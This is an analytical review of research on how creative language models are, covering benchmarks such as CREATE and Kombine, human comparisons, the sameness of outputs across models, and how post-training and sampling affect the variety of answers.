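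Resampling gives GPT-4.1 the highest score in the study, well above Sonnet 4.6's 13.4 for a single answer. It takes GPT-4.1 about 3,300 tokens, three times as many as one answer, but Sonnet 4.6 used nearly four times that. The comparison isn't quite fair, since pooling several answers from Sonnet 4.6 would presumably raise its score too. Still, GPT-4.1's gain shows that one answer leaves out many good paths the model could have given. The resampling figures for Qwen3-32B look inconsistent. It appears to get a utility of 3.1 from an average of 0.11 true paths per question, which is impossible when a path can add at most 5 points, unless the two averages cover different questions.

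More paths don't always mean more unusual ones. Wadhwa and colleagues took 300 questions and measured how far each strong path was from the closest path given by any other model, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.03 with the original prompt, 0.026 with resampling and 0.053 with the iterative method. GPT-5-mini's average rose from 0.02 to 0.06 when it had to avoid its earlier answers. Resampling mostly produces more of what other models also find, while having to avoid earlier answers leads to slightly more unusual paths. Still, all these distances are tiny, which means that for almost every strong path, another model has given something very close to it.

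### How models search for connections

Wadhwa and colleagues looked for search strategies in the reasoning of some models that anyone can download and that show their reasoning in full. These models list features of the starting person, such as films, relatives and employers. They work backwards from the end condition, or from both ends towards the middle.

In one trace, the model tries to connect the actor David Koechner to someone born in Newport Beach, California. It starts with Koechner's films and their casts, tries charities and family, and then switches to searching for famous people from Newport Beach. It considers and rules out Chris Pine, Gwen Stefani, Steve McQueen and Laird Hamilton. In between, it repeatedly returns to the idea that some co-star must have been born there. Finally, it writes templates, such as a co-star "X" born in Newport Beach, and then notes that X needs a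 real name.

This search fails mainly because the model lacks facts. It has sensible ideas about where a link might be, but it can't recall a single person born in the right town, and some of what it does recall is wrong, such as placing Michael Douglas's birth in Minneapolis instead of New Jersey. The trace supports the objection that CREATE partly tests trivia. The model also wastes tokens by returning to the co-stars repeatedly without adding a new name.

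A count of what the models consider is consistent with this. Wadhwa and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini extract every entity and relation from the traces, including repeats. Olmo's traces contain about 19 entities per question, Qwen's 27 and gpt-oss-120b's 29, which is very few for a search space with hundreds of thousands of possible chains. The models differ more in relations, with 12 for Olmo, 15 for Qwen and 24 for gpt-oss-120b, the best scorer of the three. Trying more kinds of connection may matter more than naming more people, but three models are too few to tell. A written trace may also leave out much of what a model considers.

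### Are the older tests used up?

Wadhwa and colleagues justify building a new benchmark partly by arguing that frontier models have saturated the older creativity tests. Their own evidence is thin. They tested only GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5-mini, with no people for comparison. On 212 Remote Associates items, GPT-5-mini got 86 percent right and GPT-4.1 mini only 48 percent, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The near-perfect scores that Schapiro and colleagues got from a dozen models are stronger evidence of saturation.

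On the Alternative Uses Test, both models scored about 0.8 for originality, measured as the semantic distance between the object and the proposed uses. GPT-5-mini's answer for a book scored 0.83, though its first three uses were reading, doorstop and paperweight. Few people would call reading an original use for a book, so the score reflects the scoring method more than the model's originality.

Yang and colleagues gave their picture puzzles to 11 models that handle images, and most did worse than a group of 25 people. Their experiments suggest that the models' associative ability depends on having the clue concepts in text. So only the written form of the Remote Associates Test is close to saturated.

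Published CREATE results stop at GPT-5.5, from April 2026, and the models released since then are much stronger. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which uses revised questions, reports 79 percent correct answers for Claude Fable 5.2 and a hallucination rate of 4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Greater knowledge should raise a model's CREATE score, but answering more cautiously should lower it. Newer models will also have more knowledge that the judge, gpt-oss-120b, lacks, so the benchmark may need a better judge to rank them.

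## Comparing association with analogy and blending

CREATE's questions join things that already lie fairly close together, and its score ignores whether other models gave the same answer. Kombine, the benchmark in Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues' *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), also draws on Wikidata, but it pairs famous things picked at random from different fields, and its score considers whether other models gave the same answer. The model has to connect each pair by association, by analogy and by blending, and for the last two it also has to invent a new concept from the connection. The current version of the paper, from October 2026, replaced an earlier one, Schapiro, Shashidhar and colleagues' *Combinatorial Creativity* (2025), under the same preprint entry, so older citations may refer to different work.

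The pairs come from a list of 283 well-known entities, including Bacteria, Opera, The mattress and Adam Smith, across 21 domains. The typical entity on the list has a page on 164 Wikimedia sites, such as the Wikipedias in different languages, while a typical Wikidata entry has none.

### The three tasks

An association is a path of true triples between the two things, as in CREATE. Claude Opus 5 connected Radio to The Milky Way through the song "Vincent", a radio hit. The song is a tribute to Vincent van Gogh, who painted *The Starry Night*, whose swirls depict the Milky Way. The last triple is an interpretation of the painting, but the fact-checking instructions, which Kombine takes from CREATE, allow plausible relationships.

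The path is charming, but another connection is more important. In the early 1930s, the engineer Karl Jansky detected radio waves from the Milky Way, which began radio astronomy. Kombine does not score importance, and it instructs models to find remote and uncommon links, which favors the song.

An analogy carries relations from one domain to another. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, uses the comparison of the hydrogen atom with the solar system. The electron revolves around the nucleus as planets revolve around the sun, but the comparison doesn't imply that the nucleus is yellow. People drop the attributes of the objects and keep the relations between them, especially relations that depend on one another. The sun's greater mass carries over, but not its greater heat, because only the mass helps explain why the planets revolve around it.

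In Kombine, the model writes two paths that use the same relations in the same order. For example, Claude Fable 5 compared a blue whale with a mattress. Epidermis covers the whale and hosts barnacles, which feed on plankton. Ticking, a fabric, covers the mattress and hosts dust mites, which feed on flakes of skin. The model then used the vacuum cleaner, which has no counterpart on the whale side, to invent a "whale groomer drone" that removes barnacles. This is an analogy, but a loose one by Gentner's standard, because Kombine checks only that the relations match, not that they depend on one another.

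Blending merges two things into one. In *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning*, Fauconnier and Turner (2003) give the example of a catamaran that sailed from San Francisco to Boston in 1993, trying to beat the time of a clipper from 1853. A sailing magazine reported that the crew was 4.5 days ahead of the clipper's ghost. Fauconnier and Turner call what the two voyages share, a boat sailing from San Francisco to Boston, the generic space. Imagining both boats on the same ocean at the same time creates a race, with a leader and a lead. Neither voyage had these features alone, so they count as emergent structure. In *Evaluating Creative Generative AI with Conceptual Blending*, Xi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) propose emergent structure as the mark of creativity in AI output, since raising a model's temperature adds only surface novelty.

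Given Adam Smith and Bacteria, Claude Opus 4.5 described the generic space as "autonomous agents whose local signals generate collective order without central control". Its blend was a "market colony". The colony's coordination through local signals comes from both inputs, and its division of labor from Smith alone. The colony also evolves its own exchange protocols, which the model tagged as emergent.

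### How the scoring works

Each answer gets scores for utility, surprise and originality. Utility is yes or no, and an answer that fails it gets zero for the other two.

| Task | Condition for a valid answer | What raises surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Every triple is true | Neighboring things in the path lie far apart |
| Analogy | Every triple is true, and both paths use the same relations | Things with matching roles lie far apart |
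| Blending | The generic space fits both inputs | The generic space lies far from both inputs |

Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the triples. A panel of three models (Haiku 4.5, o3 and GPT-5.4) judges the generic spaces and the inventions. It scores each invention on coherence, originality and how well it uses the connection. A blend scores highest on using the connection if both inputs contribute to the same property and something new emerges.

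Originality depends on what others answered. For every entity or relation that a path adds, the scoring program finds the five nearest ones in the pool of answers to the same pair and averages the five distances:

originality of an answer = average, over the elements it adds, of the mean distance to the five nearest elements in the pool.

This differs from CREATE's diversity measure, which compares paths only within one answer. Suppose a model connects Radio with The Milky Way once through Van Gogh and once through Galileo. The two paths have little in common, so CREATE would give nearly full credit for both. If other models also name many painters and astronomers, Kombine would give both paths low originality.

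The opposite case is a model that finds one rare idea and repeats it. CREATE would give the repeat almost no credit. Kombine adds the model's earlier paths to the pool, but they have a limited effect. If the five nearest elements to an unusual entity are all at a distance of 0.6, adding a near copy at a distance close to 0 lowers the average of the nearest five only to about 0.48.

The pool also keeps each distinct element only once, so it doesn't matter whether one model or thirty write "Vincent van Gogh". Kombine's originality is therefore a better measure of how many different answers lie nearby than of how popular an answer is. As Schapiro and colleagues acknowledge, it also can't show that an invention is new to the world.

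Kombine's instructions ask for as many associations as possible, but it averages the scores of all the associations a model gives for a pair. A model that gives one safe, true path gets 100 percent for utility, while a model that gives seven true paths and three false ones gets 70. CREATE does not penalize false paths, so it encourages models to give more paths, even risky ones.

### Results for 35 models

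Schapiro and colleagues found that, on average, 59.0 percent of the models' associations were valid, compared with 53.4 percent of their analogies and 43.4 percent of their blends. The table shows some of the models with their overall scores, which average all the scores on the three tasks.

| Model | Valid associations (%) | Valid analogies (%) | Valid blends (%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
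| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.0 | 70.0 | 83.3 | 55.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 54.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.4 | 86.7 | 56.7 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.9 | 60.0 | 83.3 | 48.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.4 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.1 | 56.7 | 33.3 | 36.0 |
| Phi-4 | 33.5 | 40.0 | 6.7 | 17.4 |
| Average of 35 models | 59.0 | 53.4 | 43.4 | 36.7 |

Small differences between models mean little. The shares of valid analogies and blends move in steps of 3.3 points, which implies about 30 pairs per task. With that many pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for a model that succeeds half the time extends about 18 points either way. Fable 5.1's share was 6.7 points higher for blends than for analogies, a difference of two answers.

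Oddly, Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, gets a larger share of valid associations than GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1. The averaging probably explains some of this, because it penalizes a model for adding riskier paths. The judge, Haiku 4.5, may also explain some of it, since Kombine rewards uncommon facts and the judge may wrongly reject some of them, as CREATE's judge did.

### The hard step in blending

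The first step in blending is to find a generic space, and models usually fail there. Schapiro and colleagues call this failure the "abstraction bottleneck". Once a model had a valid generic space, its blend was coherent 97.1 percent of the time.

Photosynthesis and Bread was one of the hardest pairs. Fable 5.1 proposed a porous carbohydrate matrix whose air pockets come from living gas exchange. This fits bread, where yeast produces the gas, but gas exchange doesn't make the air spaces in a leaf. GPT-5.6 Sol came closer with energy conversion inside a porous structure where gas spaces control the process. Yeast converts energy inside dough, but the gas spaces result from the conversion and don't control it. Among the leading models, only Opus 4.6 gave a description that the judges accepted. It described an activating agent that makes an inert substance rise into a structured, energy-rich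 product.

That answer is also questionable, because dough rises literally, while carbon dioxide and water "rise" into sugar only figuratively. The market colony has a similar weakness, because its generic space fits markets as Smith described them but not Smith himself. A generic space can nearly always be stretched to fit, so the share of valid blends depends on how much stretching the judges allow.

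The three percentages therefore don't measure difficulty on the same scale. An association passes if its facts are plausible, while a generic space passes only if a panel judges it specific and truly shared. The 97.1 percent is also less impressive than it looks, because an invented concept doesn't have to be real, and being coherent is easier than fitting two real things at once. Even so, the failures on bread are real errors about how bread or leaves work, and they support the view that finding the shared description is the hard part.

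The bottleneck doesn't affect every model. Eight of the 35 models produced valid blends more often than valid analogies, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded on 83.3 percent of the blends. For every pair, at least one model succeeded.

One suggested cause is that models lack experience of the physical world. Lynn (2026), in *Conceptual Blending in Humans and Language Models*, relates human blending to the embodied nature of thought, and Schapiro and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies that link mental imagery to combining concepts. But people, who have physical experience, also did worst on blending. A second explanation fits both people and models better. An analogy can describe one thing using a structure the other already has, while a generic space is a new description that must cover both things.

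### What association predicts

Originality in association predicted scores on the other two tasks better than any other base score did, with an average correlation of 0.47. Models with more original associations had more original analogies (a correlation of 0.73) and more original blends (0.42), and they found valid blends more often (0.48). Schapiro and colleagues read this as support for Mednick's theory that connecting distant things underlies most kinds of creativity.

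These correlations don't appear to result from how invalid answers are scored. Invalid answers get zero for originality, so counting them would automatically make a model with more valid answers look more original. In the published tables, which count them, the correlation between association originality and the share of valid analogies is about 0.68. Schapiro and colleagues report at most 0.22 for the same comparison, so they apparently left invalid answers out of this analysis. The result also holds when the scores use different embeddings.

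Schapiro and colleagues found in the study of word tests that Kombine scores partly follow general ability, and the correlations between Kombine's tasks don't control for it. A model that knows more rare facts will tend to give rarer elements on every task, which would produce the same pattern whether or not association is the root of creativity. The comparison also uses only one benchmark, so it can't show that association originality predicts creative work elsewhere.

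### Repeated inventions

Different models often invent nearly the same concept from the same pair. Schapiro and colleagues compared the properties of 2,070 invented concepts and found that 19.9 percent shared at least two nearly identical properties with another model's concept for the same pair. For Opera and Documentary film, Fable 5.1 invented a "testimony opera" and Gemini 3.7 Flash a "docu-opera". Both include archival footage and sung testimony, and take their melodies from speech.

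These aren't entirely original either. The composer Steve Reich was building melodies from recorded speech in the 1980s, and *Three Tales*, his 2002 work with the video artist Beryl Korot, is a documentary video opera. The two models may have resembled each other because both had learned about works of this kind.

The one-in-five figure depends heavily on the definition. Two properties count as the same if their cosine is at least 0.674, a threshold that only 1 percent of all property pairs reach. But a blend with five properties is still compared with about 170 properties from the other 34 models' blends, so some match is very likely. In fact, 94.7 percent of blends share at least one property with another. Comparisons that use the same threshold are more informative. Blends shared two or more properties 37.3 percent of the time, and analogies only 2.6 percent.

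Some of that gap comes from the tasks themselves. All the models blend the same two inputs, and anything made from opera and documentary film will probably involve singing and footage. In an analogy, each model chooses which features to transfer, so the inventions can differ more.

Two models from the same company were also 2.3 times as likely to produce such a repeat as two models from different companies. The effect was strongest for DeepSeek and Anthropic, while OpenAI's models repeated one another slightly less than models from different companies did. *CreativeBench* (2026), which measures creativity with computer code, found that larger models are more correct but less divergent. Schapiro and colleagues counted repeats only among models, so we can't tell from their figures whether people would repeat one another less.

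### People on the same tasks

Schapiro and colleagues recruited 120 adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 75 after screening out those who seemed to have used AI. Each person did five pairs per task, after a worked example and an easy warm-up. Their associations were valid 22.1 percent of the time, their analogies 32.9 percent and their blends 12.8 percent. They scored 13.7 overall, while the weakest model, Phi-4, scored 17.4.

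Much of this gap comes from people giving fewer valid answers. A skipped item scores zero, the same as a bad answer. Paid volunteers have little reason to struggle with the fifteenth strange pair, while a model nearly always writes something. People also had to break their ideas into chains of triples, an unfamiliar way to write.

People's valid connections were about as good as the models' on the other measures. Dividing the average scores by the share of valid answers gives people 0.63 for surprise and 0.35 for originality on association, compared with 0.67 and 0.32 for Opus 4.6, the best model on that task. This comparison is rough, because the program measured people's originality against other people's answers. People were much weaker at inventions, making proper use of the mapping in about one in six of their valid analogies, compared with nearly three quarters for Opus 4.6.

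The judges are another source of doubt. To check the panel, one of the paper's authors rated 60 items without knowing which model had produced them or what the panel had decided. The author agreed with the panel's majority on 66 percent of 150 judgments, and on 75 percent of the 96 where all three judges agreed, so agreement on the other 54 must have been about 50 percent, no better than chance. The ranking of models barely changes when only unanimous items count, but unanimous judges can still be wrong. The check also covered only models' answers, so we don't know whether the panel treats people's plainer phrasing fairly.

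Still, judging errors alone probably can't explain the difference in averages. If the panel had wrongly rejected half of the people's valid blends, the people's true share would be about 26 percent, far below the models' 43.4 percent.

A study with human judges also found that models score higher than people on average. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026) asked 140 people and seven models to invent features for everyday products. Half of the ideas had to draw on a random source, such as a cactus for a backpack. After o3 had rewritten every idea in the same style, about a thousand people rated them from 1 to 5. With a random source, people's ideas averaged 2.93 for originality, compared with 3.83 for o3 and 3.76 for Claude Sonnet 4. Every model except Llama 3.3 70B scored significantly higher than people.

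The most original tenth of people's ideas from random sources was rated as original as the models' best tenth but 0.81 points less useful. One person, given a pickle as the source, designed a green desk that smells of vinegar. When the product was a car, many people proposed bumpy green paint, while a model proposed capsules of brine that seal scratches. Liu and colleagues conclude that people tend to transfer surface features and models tend to transfer structure. The pickle examples clearly illustrate this difference, but the conclusion rests on ratings of all 1,400 ideas by the study's first author alone.

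The pattern fits what psychologists know about analogy. Gentner (2025) explains in *Analogy* that people are easily drawn to surface similarity. In one experiment, participants had to argue a case using an analogy, and popular films they had seen offered suitable ones. When the case resembled a film on the surface, 70 percent used the film, compared with 30 percent when only the underlying situation matched.

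But Gentner also reports that people get better at finding purely structural matches as they gain expertise. The people in both studies were ordinary volunteers, so experts might do considerably better. *Probing and Inducing Combinational Creativity in Vision-Language Models* tested a related task, understanding images in which artists merged two things. The best models did better than the average person but worse than experts. Schapiro and colleagues expect that scientists and artists may score higher on Kombine than their volunteers did.

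People and models also drew on different material in their associations. Models more often named people and places, such as Galileo and London, and linked them through authorship or study, while people more often used everyday objects, such as rocks and the sun, and linked them through movement or cause. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that people and models working together might therefore cover more ground than either group alone, but they didn't test this.

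## Why models return the same few associations

A model can combine very distant concepts in one answer and still give that same answer to everyone who asks. GPT-5.4 comes close to this on the DAT. Schapiro and colleagues collected 40 lists of ten words from it at each of three temperatures, and "quasar" appeared in 39 lists at temperature 1, 38 at 1.5 and all 40 at 2. The lists at temperature 1 could have contained 400 different words, but GPT-5.4 used 98. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put "justice" in every list and used 131 different words. These two models ranked first and fifth on the test.

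A model can score well without this much repetition. Command R+, a 2024 model from Cohere, ranked 14th of 55 and used 351 different words. Its most common word, "galaxy", appeared in seven lists. But some of its variety came from words that broke the rules, such as "bewilder" and "saunter", which aren't normally nouns and appeared at higher temperatures.

Repetition does no harm to someone who asks a model one question, but it becomes a problem when thousands of people ask the same thing, or when a researcher asks a thousand times hoping for an idea nobody has had. In those cases the ability that matters is output diversity, which none of the word tests predicts.

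### Counting the different answers

The hard part of measuring output diversity is deciding when two answers are meaningfully different. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as one. The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs by this rule and trained a small model on 1,000 of them to make the same judgment. The model agreed with the human labels on 79 percent of the other 100 pairs, although the appendix gives 71 percent.

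The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "List a capital city in Africa". A model answers each one ten times at temperature 1. One score is the number of distinct answers. The other, utility, also takes account of quality:

utility = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − pᵏ) × sum over the k answers of pⁱ⁻¹ × (quality of answer i if it is new, otherwise 0).

Here k is 10 and p, the user's patience as in CREATE, is 0.8. A separate model trained on people's preferences rates quality from 1 to 10. Suppose every answer has a quality of 8. A model that repeats its first answer nine times scores 1.8, and a model with ten different answers scores 8. A model with only three different answers scores 4.4 if they are its first three, but 3.1 if they come first, fourth and eighth, because fewer users would read as far as the later ones.

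GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 distinct answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.7, but its utility was 2.8, lower than GPT-4o's 3.3, because many of its answers were poor. Gemma 2 2B, also small, had the highest utility, 4.6. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. In the Gemma 2 family, the average fell from 5.7 to 3.3 and then 3.0 as model size increased. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4o, which was slightly more varied than GPT-4o mini. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

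For comparison, eight of the paper's authors answered 100 of the prompts. Asked for the best car of 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers the paper prints. Zhang and colleagues think the eight understate human variety because they all work at one institution. But the eight also knew what the benchmark was for, which could have made their answers more varied. One person asked eight times would probably name the same car each time. A group of people is therefore the right comparison for a model that serves millions of users, but not for a model acting as a single adviser.

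### Sameness within and between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether different models also repeat one another. They collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended questions that people had put to ChatGPT, and measured the similarity of two answers as the cosine between their embeddings. The average similarity among a single model's answers to a question was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases.

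In the paper's best-known example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time. When plotted in two dimensions, their answers formed two visible groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Reanalysis has weakened some of this evidence and confirmed the rest. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label what each answer compares time to. Of 2,150 answers from the original study, 90 percent used the river and only 3 percent used weaving, so one metaphor was dominant and many were rare. The answers are therefore more concentrated than the two groups suggest, since two picked at random would both use the river about 81 percent of the time. But time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, ranking first or second for sameness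 on most measures.

Their more important objection is to the baseline Jiang and colleagues used, the similarity between answers to unrelated questions, which is usually close to 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be more similar than that, because they share a topic and a format. Describing time as a river and describing it as a thief are different ideas, yet answers that differ in this way typically have a similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs exceed 0.8. In the original study, 61 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share that different ideas would produce, so a real effect remains, but it is much smaller than the original comparison implied. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes that comparison as only a reference for the scale.

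Another of the original measurements also lacks a human baseline. The 50 most similar answers to a question come from about eight of the 25 models on average. The figure would be one if the models' answers were completely separate, and about 22 if the models were impossible to tell apart. Interpreting the eight requires the same figure for 25 different people, which nobody knows. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

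Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three of the word tests to 102 people and to seven models from seven companies. (The journal PNAS Nexus published the study in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*.) They scored each answer for originality in the usual way, then measured the semantic distance between different respondents' answers to the same item.

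| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between respondents, models | Distance between respondents, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses Test | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| DAT | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individual models' answers are about as original as people's, but the models resemble one another far more than people do on all three tests. Some of the gap on the Alternative Uses Test comes from phrasing. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which is half the original gap but still a large difference. Five Llama models were about as similar to each other as models from unrelated companies were, so switching to another company's model adds little variety. In Kombine's results, however, models from the same company repeated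 each other's inventions more often, which suggests that switching companies may help.

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compares models released since 2023 on the Alternative Uses Test and on Jiang and colleagues' 100 questions, and finds that answers have become more alike over time. The comparison uses embeddings, so a shared writing style could explain part of the trend even if the ideas stayed equally varied.

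### Post-training

The clearest evidence about causes comes from comparing base models with the assistants developers made from them. Schapiro and colleagues compared five such pairs, collecting 40 DAT lists from each model at temperature 1. The base models received the same instructions as the assistants, framed as a text to continue.

| Model | DAT score, base | DAT score, assistant | Distinct words, base | Distinct words, assistant | Assistant's most repeated word |
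|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 84.0 | 341 | 13 | basket (40 of 40 lists) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 87.6 | 331 | 236 | fjord (19) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 | 76.1 | 298 | 120 | ocean (33) |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2 | 81.2 | 351 | 15 | apple (40) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.5 | 77.9 | 159 | 99 | silence (35) |
| Average | 77.4 | 81.4 | 296 | 97 | |

Post-training raised the average score by four points and cut the number of distinct words by two thirds. The loss of variety is the firmer result because it happened in all five pairs. Two of the assistants gave almost the same list every time, using only 13 and 15 different words in 40 attempts. Most of the gain in score came from Gemma, while the other four models gained less than two points on average. The base models averaged only a point below the human average of 78.4, so they weren't rambling.

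Why would post-training do this? One part of it uses reinforcement learning, which makes answers more probable if they receive a high reward. The reward usually comes from a reward model, which has learned to predict which answers people prefer. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In that setup, the best possible result gives each answer a new probability proportional to

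old probability × e^(reward ÷ β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model compares time to a river in half of its answers, and to a thief or a weaver in a quarter each. The reward is 1.0 for the river and 0.8 for the other two. With β at 0.1, the river's share rises to 88 percent, and with β at 0.05 it rises to 98 percent. The three metaphors may be almost equally good, but a small, consistent preference is enough to nearly eliminate two of them. With no penalty at all, the best strategy is to give the top answer every time.

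Training on example answers can have a similar effect if each prompt has only one example. Zhang and colleagues argue that both stages of training teach a model to associate a prompt with a single response, but they didn't test this.

The argument depends on reward models preferring one of several equally good answers. Jiang and colleagues looked for this preference by having 25 people rate each of 750 answers. Reward models agreed with the average human rating much less on answers of similar quality than on the full set. They interpret the drop as a sign that reward models separate answers that people consider equal. Part of the drop is unavoidable, though, because when people rate every answer in a group about the same, most of the remaining differences are noise, which no reward model could predict well.

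The five pairs can't show which part of post-training is responsible, because each finished assistant went through all of it. The models are also small and old, and the companies behind the leading models don't release base versions for comparison. Still, something in post-training clearly reduces variety, and none of the other proposed causes has such direct evidence.

### Predicting one word at a time

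A different explanation is that models learn by predicting one word at a time, which Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* is a poor way to learn creative leaps. They start from puns such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it before choosing "shoes" and "spies".

Their simplest toy task has the same structure. There are a few parents, each with its own children, and a valid string consists of two children of the same parent followed by that parent. Say parent A has children a1, a2 and a3, and parent B has b1, b2 and b3. Then "a1, a2, A" is valid and "a1, b2, A" isn't. Each parent allows six strings, since the order of the children matters, which makes 12 in total. The model might see eight of them during training. It then has to produce the other four without ever having seen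 a list of which children belong to which parent.

1. The first item is easy, because any child will do.
2. The last item is also easy. The model only has to learn that A goes with a1, a2 and a3.
3. The middle item is the difficult one. If training included "a1, a2, A", the simplest lesson is that a2 follows a1. To write "a1, a3, A", which it has never seen, the model has to work out that a1 belongs to A and then recall A's other children, all before A has appeared in the string.

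If the strings began with the parent, as in "A, a1, a3", there would be no leap, because any child of A is acceptable in each of the next two positions. Both versions contain the same facts, and only the order makes the original one hard for a model that learns word by word.

The score is the share of a model's strings that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. Suppose a model writes ten strings. Five are copies from training, one mixes up the families, and four are valid and new, but two of those four are identical. That leaves three distinct new strings out of ten, so the score is 0.3.

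Nagarajan and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method in which the model learns to predict the whole string at once, without seeing the correct earlier items. A two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with the second method scored higher and copied less on all four of their tasks. In one of the harder tasks, the model must name three points that are all connected to each other. Reordering the items doesn't help in that task, because each choice depends on the other two.

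They describe word-by-word training as inefficient. It does learn the tasks, but it makes poor use of limited examples, and real models have seen far more text than any toy model. Models that reason before answering can also get around the simplest task by writing down the punchline first and then composing the joke.

This account also can't explain "quasar", because the base models in the five pairs learned by predicting one word at a time, yet they used three times as many different words as the assistants. Word-by-word learning might still make models worse at finding connections that nobody has written down, a skill the DAT doesn't require. Post-training would make a model repeat a few of the associations it has, while word-by-word learning would limit how many new ones it can form.

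### Answers that a model knows but doesn't give

Models usually know other answers besides the ones they repeat. Zhang and colleagues kept a model's earlier answers in the conversation and asked each time for a different one. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro then gave about as many distinct answers as the eight people did. On CREATE, too, models found many more good paths when they had to avoid their earlier ones.

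The rare metaphors for time are weaker evidence of variety than they seem. Schaeffer and colleagues found sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers among 750 answers from 15 recent models. But 132 of the answers listed several metaphors, and those came mostly from five models. Of the answers that settled on one metaphor, 85 percent compared time to a river.

Recalling a second African capital is easier than joining two facts that no text has joined. The toy task tests this second ability on a small scale, because the model has to combine facts stored in its own parameters. After ordinary training, it did so less often than it could have. A model could fail to suggest fish oil for Raynaud's disease for the same reason, even if it had learned both halves of the argument. If so, better recall of separate facts wouldn't help.

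### What raises variety

Raising the temperature, the obvious remedy, seems to do little for the strongest models. GPT-5.4 used 98 different words at temperature 1 and 99 at temperature 2. If "quasar", which opens all the lists the paper prints, had a 39 in 40 chance at temperature 1 and a single rival word had the rest, doubling the temperature would take the square root of its odds, reducing them from 39 to 1 to about 6 to 1. "Quasar" should then have appeared in around 86 percent of lists, or fewer with more rivals, but it appeared in all of them. Either the model is much more certain than 39 in 40, or the setting had little effect on it. For Claude, the higher settings may not have applied, because Anthropic's developer interface accepts temperatures only up to 1.

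Min-p sampling is meant to avoid the nonsense that high temperatures produce by ruling out words that are much less probable than the most probable one. Jiang and colleagues used it at temperature 2 with a cutoff of one tenth of the most probable word's probability, and the share of cases with a similarity above 0.8 fell from 79 to 61 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that human ratings that min-p's inventors collected show no advantage in variety or quality over ordinary sampling, so its limited effect here is weak evidence about other remedies.

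**Asking for originality** helps a little. Wenger and Kenett's strongest instruction told the model it was taking a creativity assessment and promised it $200 for the highest score. This raised the distance between models' answers on the Alternative Uses Test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people, and made individual answers slightly more original. An instruction to be "unoriginal, bland, and soulless" also raised the distance, to 0.492, so some of the gain may come simply from changing the instruction.

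Rewording the request changes the answers' embeddings a lot, but its effect on the ideas is doubtful. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models that they were poets known for startling imagery, the number of independent directions in which the answers' embeddings spread rose from about 44 to 120 across 12 topics. The share of classifiable answers that gave the most common idea on a topic fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and about twice as many answers were impossible to classify. Nobody rated the quality of the answers. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of prompts meant to break habits of thought, similarly reports that its prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models still proposed similar solutions, mostly digital ones.

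**Rewarding association** during training can improve individual answers. *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) used language models to grade answers on how unusual, numerous, varied and detailed their associations were, and trained three small models to raise that grade. Storytelling scores rose by 10 to 13 percent. Coding scores rose by 6 to 8 percent in two of the models and fell slightly in the third. The grades correlated with people's ratings of stories at 0.78, but another language model judged the final stories, so part of the storytelling gain could come from writing in a style that language models rate highly.

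Post-training might make a model's answers vary less when it is asked the same question again, though Singh and colleagues didn't measure this. The formula rewards each answer separately for unusual associations, so a model can get the highest reward every time by repeating the strangest acceptable answer. To encourage variety, the reward would have to compare a model's answers with one another, as creative utility does with paths.

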